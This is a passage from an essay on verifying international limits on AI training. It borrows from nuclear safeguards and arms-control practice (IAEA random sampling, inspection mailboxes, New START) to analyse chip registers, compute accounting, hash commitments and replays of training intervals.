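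The parties to an AI agreement would face the same choice of unit. If they set a threshold for each data centre, inspectors would know where to go, but a developer could stay below the threshold by spreading a run over several sites. A threshold for each run would avoid this problem if the parties could say where one run ends and the next begins.

### A register of chips

The nearest equivalent of a numbered missile is a numbered chip. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes, and rated the feasibility of each. Of the three she discusses in detail, the most feasible is a public database of news, research papers and shipping records about AI, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers, on things like their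 computing use, come next. The third is a "Hardware Inventory Report", the counterpart of the physical inventory listing, which would be a confidential list of all the chips, memory, network equipment and other hardware in a data centre. Krawec gives this a low rating because it needs a central body with the power to demand it.

That objection is weaker for an agreement between two governments, since the United States and Russia ran New START without such a body. Scale may be the greater difficulty, because New START covered at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side, whereas one large data centre can hold more than 100,000 AI chips. If the operator replaced 5% of them in a year, it would have to report 5,000 changes, more than twice the number of notifications made each year under New START. Software would have to generate the reports, and inspectors could check only a small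 random selection of serial numbers.

A register would be most useful if it began at the chip factory, as New START's coverage of missiles did. Each chip would then have a declared owner and location, which Shavit's proposal for random chip inspections depends on. However, the register would not show how the chips had been used. It is like the inventory in nuclear material accounting, where a balance also needs a record of what went in and out.

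### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is an attempt to supply such a balance. Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers should first check whether a developer's declared jobs are accurate, for instance by replaying parts of them. They should then check that the jobs add up to the total computation expected from the data centre, which they would estimate with power meters or other sensors. In its simplest form:

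sum of declared work = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves. It is always well below 100% in large training runs, because chips wait for data and for each other. If the right-hand side is clearly larger than the left, the chips have done undeclared work. Like MUF, this difference could reveal an omission even if every declared job were genuine.

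A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, could perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If a developer declares jobs totalling 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, that implies a utilisation of 40%. If the chips actually achieved 45%, they performed another 3.9 × 10^24 undeclared FLOP, equal to the output of about 1,100 of the chips over the same period. To notice, the verifier would have to know the true utilisation to within a few percentage points.

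In this example, five percentage points of uncertainty about utilisation could hide undeclared work equal to 12.5% of the declared total. The IAEA expects an error of 1% in the balance of a plant that extracts plutonium, 4% in a scrap store and 25% in a waste store. Compute accounts this uncertain would be closer to those of a waste store than to those of a working plant.

Baker and colleagues list estimating utilisation as an open research problem. They want a method that takes a declared job and a description of the data centre, and predicts how efficiently the job should run and how much power it should draw. Power readings alone are not enough, since a chip busy with secret work looks much like one busy with declared work. Timing a replay would help the verifier estimate the job's speed, but a small trusted cluster would not reproduce the delays of a network connecting thousands of chips.

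The developer also has more control over this figure than a plant operator has over a weighing scale's error. It could declare a wasteful version of its program and run an efficient one, or blame lost hours on crashes and broken chips. Such claims would work much like MUF tuners, so a verifier would need separate evidence for them, such as repair records.

An attribution rule like the one in START I could avoid part of the problem. The parties might count every hour that a chip is switched on as a fixed number of FLOP, regardless of how much computation it actually did. Inspectors would then need to verify only how many chips were running and for how long. The rule would be unfair to developers with inefficient software, and each counted hour would represent more actual training as software improved. It also wouldn't show whether the hours went into one large model or several small ones.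 But a limit on a company's total training, unlike a limit on each model, could probably work despite those faults.

### What counts as one run

A limit on individual models requires a definition of a training run, and modern training makes this difficult. If a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining a model and another 2 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the model complies with a limit of 6 × 10^25 FLOP only if the definition excludes reinforcement learning. The definition must also settle whether to count compute spent on other models that contributed to this one, such as a larger model that generated some of its training data (distillation) or two experimental versions whose weights were averaged with its own.

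The European Union's AI Act counts the computation used for all activities intended to improve a model before its release, and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. This would include reinforcement learning. A definition that covered only the computation used to update the model's weights would leave out much of that stage, because the chips spend a large part of it generating the model's attempts at its tasks. For distillation, the developer has to count the computation used to generate the data, but the Act does not make clear whether it must also count the computation used to train the larger model that produced the data.

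Declarations of jobs would be easier to check than declarations of models. A job would be one continuous use of a listed set of chips. Its declaration would give the start and end times, hashes of the weights and data it began with, hashes of the weights it produced, and the total compute in FLOP. Each hour of each chip would appear in exactly one job, so that the declared hours could be checked against the total chip-hours. For every model above a certain size, the developer would also declare its ancestry, meaning the jobs and earlier models that contributed to it. Agreed counting rules would then determine the model's total compute.

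Merged models need such a rule. If the three versions in the example shared the same pretraining and each then received 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP of separate training before the merger, adding up their complete histories gives 16.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the shared stage once gives 6.5 × 10^25, the amount of computation the chips actually performed. Nuclear accounting offers a precedent for tracking mergers. An operator that combines two batches of material reports the matching decreases and increases together, so that inspectors can trace the new batch to the old ones.

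For distillation, it may be enough to add the compute used to generate the data to the smaller model's total, provided that the larger model has its own declaration. If the larger model's training compute also counted, the total for a small model trained on a few thousand answers from a commercial chatbot would include all the compute used to train the chatbot. Leaving out that training compute would be risky if the larger model came from a country outside the agreement, or from before the agreement took effect, because no limit would have applied to it.

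Failed experiments would also have to appear in the list of jobs, even if they did not count towards any model. Similarly, nuclear waste that an operator sets aside as unrecoverable for the time being leaves the plant's inventory but remains under IAEA safeguards. If a developer later reused the weights from an abandoned experiment, the original job would already be on the list and would then count towards the new model.

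The parties would also have to decide when a run begins to count. Missiles came under New START when they left the factory, but a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. A limit on training therefore has to apply from the first job, before anyone knows whether the model will be worth keeping.

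## Fixing the declaration before the inspected party knows what will be checked

Even a precise declaration proves little if the inspected party can change it after learning what the inspectors will check. Suppose a plant lists 200 full cylinders of uranium but has emptied one of them. If the plant learns on Monday that inspectors will weigh that cylinder on Friday, it can refill the cylinder from another, or correct the entry and blame a typing error. The inspectors will then find nothing wrong, however carefully they drew the sample.

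*Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) lists three conditions for drawing conclusions about a whole plant from a random sample. Every item must have a chance of selection. The operator must declare what each item contains before knowing which ones the inspectors will verify. The operator must also not alter a selected item before the inspectors reach it.

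Ordinary nuclear accounts do not meet these conditions when material moves through a plant quickly. Under the model agreement of 1972, a state must report a change in inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurs, so a delivery on 1 March may first appear in a report sent on 30 April. By then the plant may have turned the uranium into fuel and shipped it.

### The mailbox

In 1984 David Gordon and Jonathan Sanborn of Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, proposed a "mailbox" for declarations, which accepts new entries but does not let the operator change old ones. Each day the operator records in it what has arrived and what the plant has produced, then keeps each item on site for an agreed number of days. Inspectors come on randomly chosen dates with little or no warning, open the mailbox and pick from the items still within their holding period.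 Because the operator made every entry without knowing whether anyone would check it, the inspection results are also evidence about items that came and went between visits.

At the end of the 1980s, the IAEA tried random inspections on two hours' notice at a General Electric fuel plant in the United States. Sanborn and Lu report in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection* that the agency had hoped to verify all the material flowing through the plant but could not, apparently in part because there was no mailbox.

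The next trial, at Westinghouse's fuel plant in South Carolina, did have one. It was a desktop computer in a sealed aluminium box, with openings for the floppy disk drive and the cables. The keyboard was inside, where staff couldn't reach it. Every working day for six months in 1993, plant staff switched on the computer and inserted a disk with the latest changes. These covered uranium cylinders that had arrived or entered the process, and fuel assemblies (finished bundles of fuel rods) the plant had completed, packed or shipped. The computer added its own date to every entry, and the staff also faxed the data to Vienna.

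IAEA inspectors visited the plant eight times unannounced. A later paper, *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, reports that they usually travelled straight from Canada, where the agency has a regional office. They asked for the plant's own inventory list, unsealed the computer and copied the entries made since the last visit. Their software picked out the items still within their holding time, and the inspectors drew a few at random. They put temporary seals on these so that nobody could alter them unnoticed, and did most of the measuring after the first day. On average, they identified the assemblies they would check about three hours after arriving.

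On a typical visit, the mailbox listed about 160 assemblies in the plant, about 24 of which were still within their holding time. The inspectors identified these 24 by their tags, then tested about three with a gamma-ray detector and about two with a neutron detector that measures uranium-235 content.

Fishbone and colleagues concluded that the mailbox and unannounced visits were practical at a large plant. Staff filed about 80% of the entries for assemblies one day after the event, and another 15% after three days because of weekends. The holding time was harder to keep, because the plant could not always delay production for the planned seven days until June and four days in July and August. It packed about 20% of the assemblies within four days of making them and 40% within seven.

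Early packing undermines the condition that every item must have a chance of selection. A random visit is much less likely to catch an assembly that leaves after one day instead of seven, and the plant decides which assemblies leave early. An honest plant will choose them to suit its customers, but a plant that had falsified some assemblies would pack those first.

A Swedish trial in 1995 and 1996, which Sanborn and Lu also review, avoided this problem. Each week, the company ABB Atom declared what it would do the following week, and inspectors could reach the process within 30 minutes and check almost any material in the plant. But the inspectors lacked the resources to check enough material for an adequate chance of finding defects, and the plant could have substituted material from one customer's order for another's.

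Short-notice random inspections have since become typical for checking deliveries at plants that make fuel from natural or low-enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017). Operators normally report a delivery on the day it arrives and keep the material for an agreed minimum time, so the plant needs enough separate storage space.

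### More visits or longer waits

Centrifuge plants enrich uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, and receive and ship it in steel cylinders. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, worked out how a mailbox could operate at such a plant. They looked for plans with a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 within a year, the IAEA's goal for low-enriched uranium. Their example plant could hold its cylinders for 32 days and receive 6 random visits a year, or hold them for 20 days with 10 visits, 14 days with 14 visits, or 11 days with 18. Halving the holding time roughly doubles the number of visits needed. Boyer and colleagues thought both sides could accept 10 to 14 visits a year.

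Holding declared cylinders does not help if the operator brings in undeclared uranium, enriches it and takes it away again. When Boyer and colleagues wrote, inspectors visited centrifuge plants up to 17 to 21 times a year but had no means of detecting this. The researchers proposed that operators should also record, almost as it happened, where in the plant they connected each cylinder, how much it weighed, and when they connected and disconnected it. An inspector who arrived at random and found a connected cylinder with no record in the mailbox would have evidence of undeclared production.

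The chance of catching the operator in this way depends on how long the undeclared cylinders are there. If they are present on *T* of the *T*₀ days on which the operator might take the risk, the probability that at least one of *r* random visits falls on such a day is:

P = 1 − (1 − *T*/*T*₀)^*r*

In the example, the operator has secretly kept back 20% of the plant's capacity and needs 19 days to make 75 kg. It avoids the two weeks of the announced annual inspection, which leaves 351 days, so 13 visits give a just over 50% chance that at least one falls during production. At half the speed, the operator would need about 37 days, and seven visits would be enough to pass 50%.

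Some time still passes between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival at the cylinders. Boyer and colleagues would cover this gap with cameras that would show anyone disconnecting a cylinder. The cameras could run all the time or switch on when the inspection began.

At large plants, even monthly visits might come too late. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, consider a plant with four times the capacity of Boyer's example. It could make 17 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium in a month if the operator rearranged the pipes in one of its eight units and had ten days' stock of low-enriched uranium. They suggest instruments that measure the flow continuously without an inspector present. These instruments might also let cylinders leave the plant without waiting for a visit, but would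 need an extraordinarily low rate of false alarms.

### How much warning inspectors give

The notice that an inspected party can safely receive depends on how quickly it could hide a violation. The older agreements differ widely:

| Inspection | Time from notice to access |
|---|---|
| Routine IAEA inspection, plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | at least 24 hours |
| Routine IAEA inspection, most other plants | at least one week |
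| IAEA access to centrifuge halls | at most two hours |
| Westinghouse trial | no advance notice |
| New START inspection of a base | at most 24 hours after the inspectors named the base |

The IAEA's ordinary notice periods are minimums that protect the operator from disruption, while the limit for centrifuge halls is a maximum that protects the inspectors. Under paragraph 84 of the model agreement, the agency may also make some of its routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". But it must take account of the plant's operating plans and, whenever practicable, tell the state the general periods when it expects to inspect.

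The two-hour limit came out of talks between 1980 and 1983 among the IAEA, its European counterpart Euratom and the countries with centrifuge technology. The participants expected inspectors to enter the centrifuge halls 4 to 12 times a year, depending partly on how long an operator would need to convert the plant to make weapons-grade uranium. An operator that had rearranged its pipes could hardly put them back in two hours. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* sets the same limit for unannounced inspections.

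New START relied on freezing activity at the missile base to be inspected, because the base might be too far from the inspectors' arrival airport for them to reach it quickly. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the inspected side knew a team was coming but not which base it would choose. The team named the base within four hours of landing. Within an hour of that, the base had to restrict the movement of missiles and of anything large enough to hide one, the opening of silo doors and launch hatches, and work on warheads. The host then had the rest of a 24-hour period, which allowed for bad weather, to bring the inspectors there.

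When the inspectors arrived, their escorts gave them a written statement of how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile carried. The team leader chose a missile to inspect only after receiving this statement, so the host had to commit to its figures before it knew which one the team would check. The treaty also discouraged a party from emptying a base before a visit. If fewer than half of a base's deployed land-based missiles were present, the team could choose another base or leave without using up one of its yearly inspections. Similar rules covered submarines' missiles and bombers.

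Random inspection dates are less useful against a cheater who can wait until an inspection has happened before acting. Sanborn and Lu recount that Canty and Avenhaus found in a 1991 model that random inspections detected a diversion sooner, on average, than regular ones. Their model assumed that the cheater had to choose a date before the year began. Sanborn dropped this assumption a year later, and the advantage disappeared, because the cheater could then act just after an inspection. This tactic is less of a threat to a verifier that samples the stored record of a training run, because the developer has already done the work when the sample is drawn.

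### Hash commitments as a mailbox

A hash commitment can do for a training record what the sealed computer did for Westinghouse's entries. The verifier also needs to know when the hash arrived, because a hash sent after the draw is no evidence of what existed before it. A trusted timestamp usually comes from an outside service that signs the hash together with the time of receipt. Rival governments might not agree on such a service, but under Cankaya's design they don't need one, because the developer and the verifier each record when a hash arrives. The devices on the cables do not send timestamps, because someone could hide data in the last digits of the times.

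The choice of segments also has to stay unpredictable. In 1991 a group of IAEA consultants listed keeping inspection plans confidential among the practical problems of random inspections. A plan made months in advance can leak, so the parties could instead select segments with a random number that does not exist until after the filing deadline. Public services publish new random numbers at fixed times, and the parties could agree to use the first one after each deadline. They could also generate the number together. Each side would send the other the hash of a secret number, both would then reveal their numbers, and a formula combining the two would select the segments. Neither side could steer the result, as long as refusing to reveal a number counted as a failure. This would also protect the developer, because the verifier could not keep choosing the segments that revealed most about the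 developer's methods.

For training runs, the equivalent of holding items in place is a duty to retain records. This is a lighter burden, because the developer can continue the run while keeping a copy of each checkpoint until the draw, whereas Westinghouse had to keep the assemblies themselves. The whole run can therefore remain open to selection. Advance notice also matters less, because the hash would reveal any change to a file, so the developer could have a week to fetch it from an archive.

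Checking what the chips are doing at a given moment would still require short notice, but even two minutes might be too long, because an operator can switch programs much faster than a plant can reroute its pipes. Boyer's continuously running camera is a better model. Cankaya's devices on the network cables work similarly, and the random memory snapshots in Shavit's proposal serve the same purpose.

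### What a commitment cannot do

A commitment prevents later changes to a record but doesn't show that the record is true. If a developer files the hash of a forged transcript, the transcript will still match the hash a year later. The operator could likewise have entered a false figure for a cylinder in the Westinghouse mailbox, and inspectors could have exposed it only by measuring the cylinder. For a training run, the replay has to take the place of that measurement.

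Hashes also give the verifier less information than the mailbox did. At Westinghouse, the inspectors could read every entry and compare it with the plant's own list and the items in the store. They investigated the discrepancies they found, and the causes included data errors, items they could not reach and the constant movement of material. A verifier cannot distinguish the hash of a checkpoint from the hash of random noise until someone produces the file. In Cankaya's design, the verifier cannot tell what kind of file a hash belongs to unless the developer supplies a list. A developer should therefore file the basic facts of each job in readable form and use hashes only for what it needs to keep secret.

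A developer might also file two records of the same job, one true and one false, and later produce whichever suited it. The parties could prevent this by numbering the entries and accepting only one for each job. But the mailbox would contain no record of a job that the developer never entered, just as it would contain no record of an undeclared cylinder.

### Late filing, lost records and storage

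A developer that files a checkpoint's hash a week late has had a week to invent a history for it. If the sample has been drawn by then, the developer also knows whether the checkpoint will be inspected. Staff at a fuel plant could reasonably take the weekend off, but software can send a hash within seconds, so a one-hour deadline would be generous. Technical faults would still make some entries late. The parties could agree to add every late segment to the sample automatically, which would remove most of the benefit of filing late without treating each fault as a violation. Sending each hash by two routes, as Westinghouse did with its disks and faxes, would also help.

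Cankaya's rule that missing data means a failed audit is harsh, since disks break, but a developer allowed to lose records could delete incriminating ones and claim they were lost. The parties could be more lenient about checkpoints than about data. If the training is exactly repeatable, the verifier can start from the checkpoint before the missing one, replay both segments and confirm that the weights in between match the missing checkpoint's hash. This takes some extra computation, but no evidence is lost. Lost training data may be impossible to recreate, so the developer would need to keep several copies.

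A large developer could afford to store the checkpoints. For a model with a trillion weights, at 14 bytes per weight including the running averages, 1,000 checkpoints would take up 14 petabytes. At an assumed price of $30 per terabyte, the disks for two copies would cost about $840,000, less than 1% of the cost of a $100 million run. Network traffic could take up much more space, since a single cable carrying 100 gigabits per second transfers about a petabyte a day. Cankaya would allow the developer to discard traffic that it can reproduce exactly.

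The parties would also have to agree how long the developer must keep its records. *SciCheck* allows the developer to delete unselected checkpoints after each draw, but the verifier then can't check them later. Cankaya prefers to let the verifier return to old records with better software, but a large archive is a target for thieves. As a compromise, the developer could keep everything until the draw and any resulting checks were over, and then keep only the code, the data and every tenth checkpoint. If the training was exactly repeatable, the verifier could still check any segment, but this could take up to ten times as much computation.

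## How many items inspectors must check

Once a declaration is fixed, the number of items the verifier must check depends mainly on how many a cheater would have to falsify to gain anything worthwhile.

### The sampling formula

Suppose a store holds *N* items, *d* of them false, and an inspector checks *n* at random. Each false item has a chance of *n*/*N* of landing in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. The inspector misses the violation only if all *d* items escape, and the chance of that is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b*, the chance of failure that the inspector will accept, and solving for *n* gives the rule in the IAEA's glossary:

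*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

Inspectors round the result up. The true chance of missing every false item is slightly below *b*, because the formula treats false items as falling outside the sample independently, when each one that does makes the others less likely to fall outside it.

To find *d*, planners divide the amount of material that matters by the amount in each item, and round up. For example, a store might hold 200 fresh fuel assemblies, each containing 16 kg of uranium-235. The significant quantity for this kind of uranium is 75 kg, and 75/16 is 4.7, so a thief would have to empty five assemblies. The inspector needs to check 26 assemblies for a 50% chance of finding at least one of the five, 74 for 90%, and 121 for 99%.

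These figures assume that every item holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* covers the case where the contents vary and the thief takes as few items as possible. If a few of the assemblies held 19 kg each, a thief who chose those would need to take only four, and the 74 checks would have an 85% chance of detecting the theft instead of 90%.

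A thief can also take a little from many items. The IAEA calls a defect "gross" if all or most of the material is missing, "partial" if some fraction remains, and a "bias" defect if only a small fraction has gone. A thief who removed half the uranium from each assembly would have to tamper with ten of them, and one who removed 5% would have to tamper with 94. Spreading the theft over more items makes a sample more likely to include one of them, but it also makes each defect harder to detect. The agency therefore often divides a sample among two or three methods and uses the most precise one on as few items as possible. In this example, the inspector could check 74 assemblies with a quick detector, examine 42 of those with an instrument that can detect when half the fuel is missing, and measure 5 very accurately. Each stage gives a 90% chance of catching the theft it is designed for, provided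 that the instrument always detects a defect of that size.

### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The agency's safeguards agreements call for timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities, but do not specify the times or the quantities. An advisory group of technical experts supplied figures for both in 1977. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, notes that the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and that the agency accepted them as such. The quantities allow for material lost in manufacturing. The time limits are based roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb if it had already built and tested everything else.

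| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Fresh compounds of either | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either, in spent fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

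The goals in the last column come from an older edition of the glossary and apply to states where the IAEA has not ruled out undeclared activities. The agency now sets its targets state by state, after analysing how each state could obtain weapons material.

Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, disputes both sets of numbers. His organisation had proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, because a skilled designer needs much less than the agency assumes. Smaller quantities would greatly increase the inspectors' work. In a store of 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief who wants 8 kg must empty four cans, and checking 44 gives a 90% chance of detection. If 1 kg is enough for a bomb, the thief needs to empty only one can, and inspectors must check 90 for the same chance. Cochran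 also points out that a one-month goal is longer than the time needed to shape the metal, but too short for diplomacy to stop a state that inspectors have caught.

Inspectors have not always met even the existing goals. According to FDD (2017), an American think tank, the IAEA met its quantity goal in 2000 at 88% of the 276 facilities with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and fully met its timeliness goals at 85%. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, says the timeliness goals are clear but cover hundreds of very low-risk facilities, and that the agency lacks the resources to meet them everywhere.

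The agency commonly plans its samples for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. It requires a high probability before spent fuel goes into dry storage casks, because inspectors cannot easily reach the fuel afterwards. Repeated inspections raise the overall chance of detection, even at the 20% level. If material stays missing and each of 12 monthly inspections has an independent 20% chance of detecting the theft, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93%. Inspectors also cannot examine checkpoints that a developer deletes after an audit, so the last audit before deletion should be the most thorough.

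### Replaying part of a training run

In a training run, the item to be checked is the interval between two checkpoints. The parties would have to choose their own significant quantity, perhaps an amount of hidden computation. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^26 FLOP, divided into 10,000 equal intervals of 10^22, and the agreement treats 10^24 undeclared FLOP as serious. A developer that secretly did twice the declared training in some intervals would have to falsify 100 of them to hide that much. The same formula then gives the number of replays needed for a 95% chance of catching it:

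| False intervals among 10,000 | Replays for 95% detection | Share of the run repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 296 | 3% |
| 10 | 2,589 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

If false intervals make up a fixed share of the run, the number of replays needed hardly depends on the total number of intervals. When 1% are false, about 300 replays are enough whether the run has 10,000 intervals or a million. Shorter intervals therefore reduce the computation an audit requires. If inspectors divided a run into 100,000 intervals instead of 10,000, and 1,000 of them were false, they would still need about 300 replays, but each would be a tenth as long and together they would repeat only 0.3% of the computation.

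But shorter intervals mean more checkpoints. At the storage price assumed earlier for a model with a trillion weights, two copies of 100,000 checkpoints would cost about $84 million. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids storing them all, built to let customers audit a cloud company that fine-tunes models for them. The company hashes the state of the model at the boundary of every block of training steps but saves only some of the checkpoints, and recomputes the others when an audit needs them. A sealed part of a processor then replays only the block that the customer has chosen. The company's own fast chips do most of the extra work, which would be useful under a treaty, where trusted hardware is likely to be scarce. In tests on a model with 14 billion weights, this recording made training 11–28% slower, depending on block size.

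Jin and colleagues calculate that if 100 out of 1,000 blocks are false, checking 10 gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one false block. They add that a cheater who understands the system will therefore change as few blocks as possible.

A replay can also miss a false interval, for example because the test allows too much rounding error. If replays miss 20% of the false intervals tested, the 296 replays in the example give a 91% chance of detection, and the verifier needs 369 to get back to 95%.

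The verifier must also choose when to draw the sample. If it waits until the run is over, a finished model may already exist by the time it finds a violation, and the developer can copy the weights in secret. If the verifier instead drew the 296 intervals gradually during the run, and the false intervals were spread evenly, it would have a 78% chance of finding one by the halfway point. But Jin and colleagues warn that a company can learn from early audits how often its customer checks and which blocks the customer prefers, then adjust its cheating. They recommend auditing afterwards where possible. For a treaty that limits dangerous models, the earlier warning may matter more than what the developer learns from the audits, as long as the verifier draws uniformly and so has no preferences to reveal.

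### Tests that cover every interval

Sampling works well for violations that must extend over much of the run, as hidden computation usually must. If only one interval is false, such as the one where the records of two runs are joined, the 296 replays have a 3% chance of including it. To catch such cases, the verifier needs to check all 10,000 intervals with tests that take little computation, as Baker and colleagues recommend.

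One such test checks that the hash of the weights at the end of each interval matches the hash at the start of the next. This takes almost no computation and prevents the developer from swapping the weights between intervals. Any change has to happen inside an interval, where a replay could find it.

The verifier can also measure how far the weights moved in each interval. Shavit suggests that developers may need to disclose these distances so that the verifier can decide which parts of the transcript to replay. A trusted cluster could calculate the distances itself, but it would have to read every checkpoint. For a model with a trillion weights, the calculation takes a few trillion operations per interval, less than a billionth of the number used to train the model over that interval.

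In the example, a developer hiding all 10^24 FLOP in one interval would have to do 101 times the declared training there, and the weights would probably move much further than in neighbouring intervals. To avoid this, it would have to spread the hidden work over many intervals, where random sampling can find it. A join between two independently trained models should also cause a large jump in the weights. If the distance test flagged such a join 80% of the time and the verifier replayed every flagged interval, the chance of detecting the join would rise from 3% to about 80%.

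These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has established how well a distance test works against a developer that designs its run to defeat it. Honest runs also jump, for example after a change in the learning rate, so the threshold must allow for that. Small edits, like the skipped adjustments that Xia and colleagues' ranking mostly missed, are even harder to detect. If a single altered interval can break a rule, such as a ban on certain training data, the verifier would have to replay nearly the whole run or rely on tests of the finished model.

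### Sampling chips instead of intervals

All these calculations start from a run that the developer has declared. Shavit's plan to inspect randomly chosen chips applies similar arithmetic to a run that it may have concealed. The items are now the owner's chips, and the false ones are those that took part in the run and have saved a hash of its weights. Shavit's formula for the number of chips *s* to inspect in each monitoring period is:

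*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (*H*/(*aTC*))(1 − e^(−*f T*ₘ)))] × *T*ₘ/*T*

Here *p* is the desired detection probability, *H* the size in FLOP of the run to be caught, *a* the number of FLOP a chip can do in a day, and *C* the number of chips the owner has. The run lasts *T* days, inspectors take a sample every *T*ₘ days, and each chip saves *f* snapshots a day on average. *H*/(*aT*) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in *T* days, so *H*/(*aTC*) is their share of the owner's chips. The expression with the exponential is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. The final factor spreads the inspections over the length of the run.

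In his main example, an owner has 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and uses at least 314 of them for a year on a run of about 10^25 FLOP. If each of those chips saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of them will have at least one after a month, so a chip chosen at random from the 100,000 has a 0.3% chance of exposing the run. Inspectors need to examine 771 chips a year, or about 64 a month, for a 90% chance of detecting the run. The IAEA's formula gives 731 for 314 false items among 100,000, and nearly all the difference arises because some of the 314 chips have no snapshot.

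Several assumptions lie behind this figure:

- The register lists all the owner's chips, and inspectors can draw any of them.
- The chips record their snapshots honestly, or an inspector can see that someone has tampered with them.
- The run uses its chips at full speed. Real runs are less efficient and need more chips, which makes them easier to catch.
- The run reaches at least 2*H*. A snapshot from the first *H* FLOP proves nothing, because the owner could have stopped there. To catch runs just above a limit, the verifier must set *H* well below it.

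Owners gain little by using fewer chips for longer, since each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that even making a run take 100 times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Splitting a run among several owners is a more serious problem because each contributes only a small share of its chips. The verifier then has to treat all the owners as one and take a much larger sample.

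Shavit estimated that doing this worldwide would require inspectors to check roughly 232,000 chips a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 FLOP. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, with most chips probably brought to a central location, this would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA employed 280 in 2021. Shavit's figure covers only the physical inspections, not the people needed to replay transcripts and trace chips through the supply chain.

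Companies' stocks have grown since 2023 and chips have become faster. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision Shavit used. The last two rows below apply his formula to an imagined owner of a million such chips:

| Run to be caught (FLOP) | Chips owned | Operations per second per chip | Chips needed for a one-year run | Inspections per year |
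|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 100,000 | 10^15 | 314 | 771 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 10 million | 10^15 | 314 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 10^15 | 4,030 | 60 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 1 million | 2.5 × 10^15 | 126 | 19,300 |
| 10^26 | 1 million | 2.5 × 10^15 | 1,270 | 1,910 |

The same run would require 25 times as many inspections, because the owner has ten times as many chips and needs only 40% as many to carry it out. Inspecting one company would then take about 19 inspectors. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP cuts the number to about 1,900 chips, which would take two inspectors. The method needs few inspectors as long as the forbidden run uses a reasonable share of the world's computing power, but it needs many more if better algorithms make smaller runs a concern.

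### When the risk of detection deters

A detection probability of 90% sounds safer than one of 50%, but either may be enough to stop a violation, depending on what the violator stands to gain and lose. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *L* the penalty and *p* the chance of detection. If the cheater keeps the gain even when caught, cheating fails to pay when

*pL* > *G*

If detection also removes the gain, a lower probability of detection is enough, because the condition becomes *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*. AI developers usually fall under the stricter first condition, because a company or government that has finished training a model can keep a copy of the weights after being caught.

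Suppose exceeding a limit is worth $1 billion to a developer and the penalty is $2 billion. To deter the developer, detection must be more than 50% likely. In the run with 100 false intervals among 10,000, this takes 70 replays instead of the 296 needed for 95%. A penalty of $20 billion would reduce the number to six. But if the penalty is smaller than the gain, no amount of inspection can deter a developer that keeps its model even when caught.

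Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, written before most of the treaties existed, that the risk of detection will not stop a potential violator unless it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. He considered the reaction of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. A regulator can fine a company under its own jurisdiction, but a rival government has only these kinds of responses, and their consequences are much harder to predict. More replays will not deter a government that does not believe the threatened response would follow.

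The calculation also depends on when inspectors detect a violation. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) studies cases where detection after a critical time no longer serves the agreement's purpose. For deterrence, the relevant *p* is then the chance of detecting a violation before that time, which may be far lower than the chance of ever detecting it.

Nobody can measure *G*, *L* or the violator's own estimate of *p* with much confidence, and the IAEA's glossary calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The inequality is still useful for comparing policies. For example, it shows that doubling a believable penalty can deter as much as doubling the chance of detection.

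### Inspection games

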